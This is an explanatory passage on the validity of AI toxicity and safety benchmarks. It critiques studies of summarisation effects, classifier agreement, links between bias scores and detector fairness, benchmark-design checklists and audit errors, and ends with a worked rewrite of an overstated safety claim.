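| Llama 2 7B | 5.9% → 3.6% | 0.0% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 2.0% | 96.6% → 77.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2% → 18.1% | 1.5% → 29.0% | 39.0% → 25.0% | 92.0% → 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.9% → 24.4% | 1.4% → 34.3% | 89.0% → 13.0% | 74.9% → 41.0% |
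| Qwen2 7B | 0.5% → 17.6% | 0.0% → 19.8% | 17.5% → 11.5% | 97.6% → 55.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.2% → 21.3% | 0.8% → 28.5% | 31.5% → 29.5% | 97.0% → 65.5% |

When summarising, the models looked less safe on three of the benchmarks but safer on HarmBench. The paper's text describes the increase on RealToxicityPrompts as if it applied to all five models, but Llama 2's score fell.

Gugg and colleagues compared the two tasks prompt by prompt, using a paired odds ratio:

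OR = prompts with a harmful result only in the original task / prompts with a harmful result only in summarisation

On 200 HarmBench prompts, Mistral's compliance rate was 89 per cent in the original task and 13 per cent in summarisation. Its ratio of 39 corresponds to 156 requests that it complied with only in the original task and 4 that counted as compliance only in summarisation.

### What the summaries show

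Gugg and colleagues call the change in behaviour alarming because many products summarise text. They believe that a well-aligned model should not reproduce or reinforce harmful content. But they never told the models this, and instead instructed them to write a summary that captured the core intent "without adding, omitting or rephrasing the input".

A model that follows these instructions will repeat a hateful statement in its summary, which a toxicity classifier will probably flag. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, it will write a sentence about what the writer wants, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone make a bomb. We would therefore expect more toxic output, fewer refusals and less compliance, which is broadly what happened. The experiment is good evidence that a score for one task does not carry over to another, but much weaker evidence that summarisation makes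 models unsafe.

Whether a summary should repeat abuse depends on what the summary is for. A moderator needs to know what an abusive post said, while a customer reading summarized product reviews may not want to see the insults. To judge the summaries, researchers would have to specify a use and have people check whether each summary reports the abuse or endorses it.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to fit finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering. Claude 3 Haiku rated the quality of the rewritten harmful prompts, with averages of 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5. With the finance versions of the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, three of the five models produced no toxic responses. Gugg and colleagues infer that specialised vocabulary easily fools the classifiers. But Perspective scored only the responses, which may really have been milder because GPT-4o had made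 the prompts less crude. Human labels for the responses would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

The paper also misinterprets its odds ratios of about 7.2 for neutral ToxiGen statements in two domains. It reports that these statements were classified as harmful more often, but by its own definition a ratio above 1 means less often. In finance, the rate of harmful classifications was zero for all five models.

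Changing the domain could also change which model looked worst. Mistral complied with 89 per cent of the original HarmBench requests, far more than any other model, but with only 15 per cent of the finance versions, fewer than Qwen2 or DeepSeek.

### Agreement between classifiers

Gugg and colleagues also ran all four classifiers on every response and measured how much each pair agreed using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement like Fleiss' κ but compares only two judges. Of the 24 values (six pairs of classifiers on four benchmarks), 22 were below 0.20, a level researchers conventionally call slight agreement. The highest was 0.384.

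Gugg and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus about what is harmful. However, the classifiers detect different things. Suppose a model refuses 75 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 25, one of them rudely. A refusal classifier marks the 25 answers as harmful, and a toxicity classifier marks only the rude one. They agree on 76 texts. If they had flagged 25 and 1 texts at random, they would have agreed on

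0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.99 = 74.5%

so κ is

(0.76 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.06

Both classifiers are correct, and κ cannot be higher when one flags 25 texts and the other flags 1. A κ near zero may therefore mean only that compliance is much more common than rudeness.

The two agreement values above 0.20 fit this explanation. Agreement was 0.384 between the refusal and compliance classifiers on HarmBench, and 0.331 between the two toxicity classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts. Gugg and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to shared training data or similar designs, but it is at least as likely that the classifiers in each pair measure similar constructs. Still, 0.331 is low for two classifiers that are supposed to detect toxicity.

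For a fairer comparison, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, used five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, and applied every benchmark's scorer to every benchmark's prompts. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers scored the same answer, so differences between scorers could not come from random variation in the models' answers.

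Changing the scorer altered a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, but for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Individual scorers still differed widely. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, flagged 97 per cent of the answers to ForbiddenQuestions prompts, while the other four scorers flagged between 12 and 45 per cent of the same answers.

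Part of this disagreement still comes from different definitions. One scorer flags anything ethically concerning, while another flags only specific harmful details. But readers are more likely to treat these five scores as interchangeable than to confuse a refusal rate with a toxicity rate. The scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which were selected because Perspective rated them highly toxic. They agreed more about answers to prompts that asked for specific information.

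### Whether bias scores predict unfair detection

If stereotype tests measure a lasting property of a language model, then a model that scores worse should become a less fair toxicity detector after further training. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tested this in 2023 with three early models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They measured gender, racial and religious bias with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and a test of embeddings called SEAT. They then trained the models on Civil Comments and measured how false positives, toxic comments caught and AUC differed between marginalised and other groups.

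On ordinary test comments, the bias scores were not consistently related to these gaps. The team then balanced the test set by swapping group names, so that all groups of the same kind appeared in similar sentences with the same share of toxic comments. On the balanced set, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with all three gaps, but StereoSet scores did not do so consistently.

The evidence is weak because three models and three kinds of bias give only nine points. The correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and the false positive gap, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.65, but it falls to about 0.16 without RoBERTa's result for religion. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also calculated correlations for each model separately, using three points each. With so few points, unrelated random numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about 29 per cent of the time. For BERT, two of the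 three correlations were negative.

The training data seemed to matter more than the bias of the original model. When the team added copies of the training comments with the groups swapped, most gaps shrank and overall AUC rose slightly. Another method, which removed patterns linked to bias from the finished detectors, reduced many gaps to zero, but AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. RoBERTa had no gap between religions on any of the three measures because the method had made it almost useless. A detector that flags nothing has the same error rates for every group, so a fairness score means little without a measure of accuracy.

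Later findings are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites some studies that found weak links between a model's bias and its behaviour after further training, and others that found stronger links when researchers adapted a model by prompting or used it to summarise. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that earlier researchers may have missed a link because they used different metrics for the original model and the application. It used the same metric for both and found that bias can carry over from the model to the application. Sharing a metric makes the comparison cleaner, but a fault in that metric can affect both measurements and produce a correlation.

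*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived bias tests with similar measurements in realistic long-form writing. Results for different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated even with each other. A company that wants to know how a model will behave in its product therefore needs to test the model in a similar use.

### What designers report, and a checklist

Most benchmark designers report little evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. These are the main figures:

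| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for its validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers name harmlessness as a typical case. The 53.4 per cent figure is generous because it includes designers who only suggested that their benchmark reflected users' needs better. The percentages also depend on who read the papers. Two reviewers independently read 46 of them, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. Only 8 per cent of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the review is better evidence about AI benchmarks in general than about toxicity benchmarks.

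Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. The examples below apply it to toxicity.

| Recommendation | Example for a toxicity benchmark |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon. | Say whether swearing at nobody in particular counts. |
| Measure only the phenomenon. | Check that cutting sentences short does not raise the score. |
| Use representative items. | Sample prompts from the conversations the claim is about. |
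| Acknowledge the limits of reused data. | Report the known faults of borrowed prompts. |
| Prepare for contamination. | Keep some prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. |
| Compare models statistically. | Give a margin of error for each toxicity rate. |
| Analyse errors. | Read flagged texts to see whether they only mention a group. |
| Justify validity. | Explain how the score relates to harm in actual use. |

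Most of these points would also have prevented faults in the inventory of stereotype benchmarks. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every point, but they ask designers to publish the completed checklist with a reason for each omission. The checklist shows what the designers considered, but not whether their scores are valid.

### Putting numbers on validity

In 2026, several teams used correlations between benchmarks to test convergent and discriminant validity. The method dates from 1959, when the psychologists Campbell and Fiske compared different tests of the same trait with tests of different traits. For example, two benchmarks' rankings of models for hate should agree more with each other than with rankings for fraud.

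*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept were often only weakly correlated. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

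BBQ tests for bias with multiple-choice questions about social groups. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, so a model may do well on BBQ mainly because it is good at reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the same method to categories of harm. Suppose that two benchmarks' model rankings for hate correlate at 0.4, but rankings for hate and fraud within one benchmark correlate at 0.7. The choice of benchmark then affects the ranking more than the kind of harm does. Agreement across benchmarks for the same harm exceeded agreement across harms within a benchmark in only four of ten categories. Concrete harms such as fraud and adult content did relatively well, but the category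 that combined hate, harassment and violence did not. The analysis is exploratory because it covers only 13 models, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model with a good hate score on one benchmark would do equally well on another.

A weak correlation between two benchmarks can't show which one is wrong, and a strong correlation can mislead too. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that larger models tend to do better on many tests, so a statistical factor that looks like an ability may mostly reflect size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that accounts for size when estimating abilities, and it predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method did. The paper covers capabilities, not toxicity, but the problem is relevant to toxicity benchmarks. Scores on two toxicity benchmarks may correlate because larger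 or newer models improve on both, even if the benchmarks measure different things.

### When the audit itself is wrong

Validity checks are also measurements, and errors can creep into them unnoticed. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined perturbation audits, in which researchers edit test items and see how the results change. Some edits affect only the format or wording. Others change an attribute that the benchmark is about, such as whether a statement is hateful. Li and colleagues compared the average sizes of these changes:

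ratio = change after attribute edits / max(change after format edits, change after rewording, 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means the attribute matters more than the presentation. The calculation ignores direction, so a toxicity detector could get a high ratio even if its scores fell when statements became hateful.

Li and colleagues applied this audit to two small models and five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, CrowS-Pairs and XSTest. They found five kinds of error that a reader could not have detected from the published numbers.

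| Error | What happened in their audit |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the scorer. | One kind of format edit left every TruthfulQA and BBQ prompt unchanged. |
| The program misreads answers. | It could interpret only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong. |
| The scoring does not follow the benchmark's rules. | A CrowS-Pairs score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but the program had counted the stereotype as the correct answer. |
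| The uncertainty calculation separates original items from their edited versions. | One ratio of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide. |
| The metric does not suit the type of benchmark. | A result of zero on BBQ could mean a fair model or a faulty test. |

Li and colleagues introduced one error while fixing another. On ToxiGen, their new program looked for the two answer words among the 50 most probable tokens. It usually found neither, so it defaulted to the more common label. They noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

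Li and colleagues set six conditions for calling a result confirmatory, and none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met them all. Three were ineligible, three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks and two counted as exploratory. But they state plainly that no result could have passed, because two of the six conditions existed only as proposals. The audit does not show that the benchmarks were invalid, although a reader who saw only "0 of 10 confirmed" could easily conclude that.

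This was a case study with 200 items per benchmark, so it cannot show how common such errors are. The team recommends that auditors publish a history of the errors they found in their own work, including the original wrong result and how much each correction changed it. This would let readers distinguish a careful audit from one whose auditors missed their mistakes.

### Opposite readings of the same result

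Correcting the program cannot fix the last error in the table. BBQ is an invariance benchmark, so a fair model should give the same answer when only the social group changes. ToxiGen is a diagnostic benchmark, so the answer should change when a statement goes from harmless to hateful.

Suppose rewording a sentence changes a toxicity detector's score by 0.02 on average. The detector gives "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, but scores "I despise immigrants" 0.6 higher than "I admire immigrants".

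| Edit | Change in score | Ratio | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" becomes "straight" | 0.0 | 0 | No change |
| "admire" becomes "despise" | 0.6 | 30 | A large increase |

The detector did well on both, but an auditor who treated every low ratio as a failure would reject the first result. Auditors therefore need to decide before the test which edits should change the score. They also need to check that the system can do the task at all. When Li and colleagues changed the groups in BBQ, one model's score did not change, but the model answered only 34 per cent of the three-option questions correctly. It may have been guessing or always choosing the same position, so its unchanged score is no better evidence of fairness than the useless toxicity detector's equal error rates.

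### Imperfect benchmarks and false assurance

An imperfect benchmark can still be better than none. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) notes that measurements led to some of the most important improvements in fairness, citing work on COMPAS and *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face analysis. Rough measurements can also reveal large differences. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination they ranked, and two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were much less stable, and one finance model moved across nine places.

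People may wrongly treat a good score as proof of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise risky behaviour by AI agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" scored higher than five of the systems tested. Without this comparison, a reader could mistake a mediocre score for evidence of judgement. *EvalSafetyGap* warns policymakers not to rely on benchmark results alone as assurance of safety.

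A developer can confirm a bad result by reading the responses, but a good result cannot rule out other faults, as the Winogender and HateCheck papers warn. An imperfect benchmark is clearly better than none for finding faults, but it may do more harm than good if a company cancels other checks because of a good score.

Wang and colleagues blame many of these problems on leaderboards, which rank models by a single score. They propose benchmark suites, collections of tests that cover different harms and keep their results separate. The right balance between harms depends on how a system is used. Some blind people want image descriptions to mention a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to a system that guesses it. Averaging a score for guessing gender accurately with a score for not guessing it would hide this conflict. Optimising a single score can also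 remove harmless uses of language, such as reclaimed slurs.

The designers of a good suite would try to cover as many relevant harms as possible and would list what they left out. Developers could then compare models on the results that matter for their product. Wang and colleagues would still allow a ranking for a well-understood application if the ranking's creators explained which values they had prioritized.

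If several tests in a suite use the same toxicity classifier, they may all repeat its errors, so researchers should check at least some of the results with different methods. A company can also advertise its best results from a suite and ignore the others, which is harder to do with a single fixed score. Choosing the tests and the acceptable results in advance would reduce this risk.

### Rewriting a claim about toxicity

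Suppose a company used the results from Gugg and colleagues to claim, "Qwen2 is safe. It almost never produces toxic language, even when provoked." On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the model's toxicity rate was 0.5 per cent, the lowest of the five models, but the claim goes beyond this evidence in several ways.

| Part of the claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Qwen2" | One 7-billion-parameter version with particular settings |
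| "safe" | Nothing about dangerous advice, privacy or other harms |
| "almost never" | About 1 flagged response in 220, so the true rate for similar prompts could be as high as 2.5% |
| "toxic language" | Text that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher, which may miss polite hostility |
| "even when provoked" | Toxic English sentence openings, not deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards |

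The margins of error that Gugg and colleagues report imply a sample of 220 prompts, and this sample size also limits comparisons between models. GPT-3.5's rate corresponds to about 7 flagged responses, compared with 1 for Qwen2. If both models were equally likely to produce each of the 8 flagged responses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that Qwen2 was less toxic than GPT-3.5 on these prompts.

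The company should also mention the summarisation result, because the rate was much higher there, and give the date of scoring, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective. Apart from that date, a defensible version would be:

"We tested Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 220 toxic English sentence openings. Perspective API scored 1 response at 0.5 or higher for toxicity (95 per cent confidence interval: 0 to 2.5 per cent). When the model summarised the same openings, about 39 summaries reached that score, but we have not checked whether they endorsed the abuse or only reported it. We did not test other languages, long conversations or deliberate attacks."
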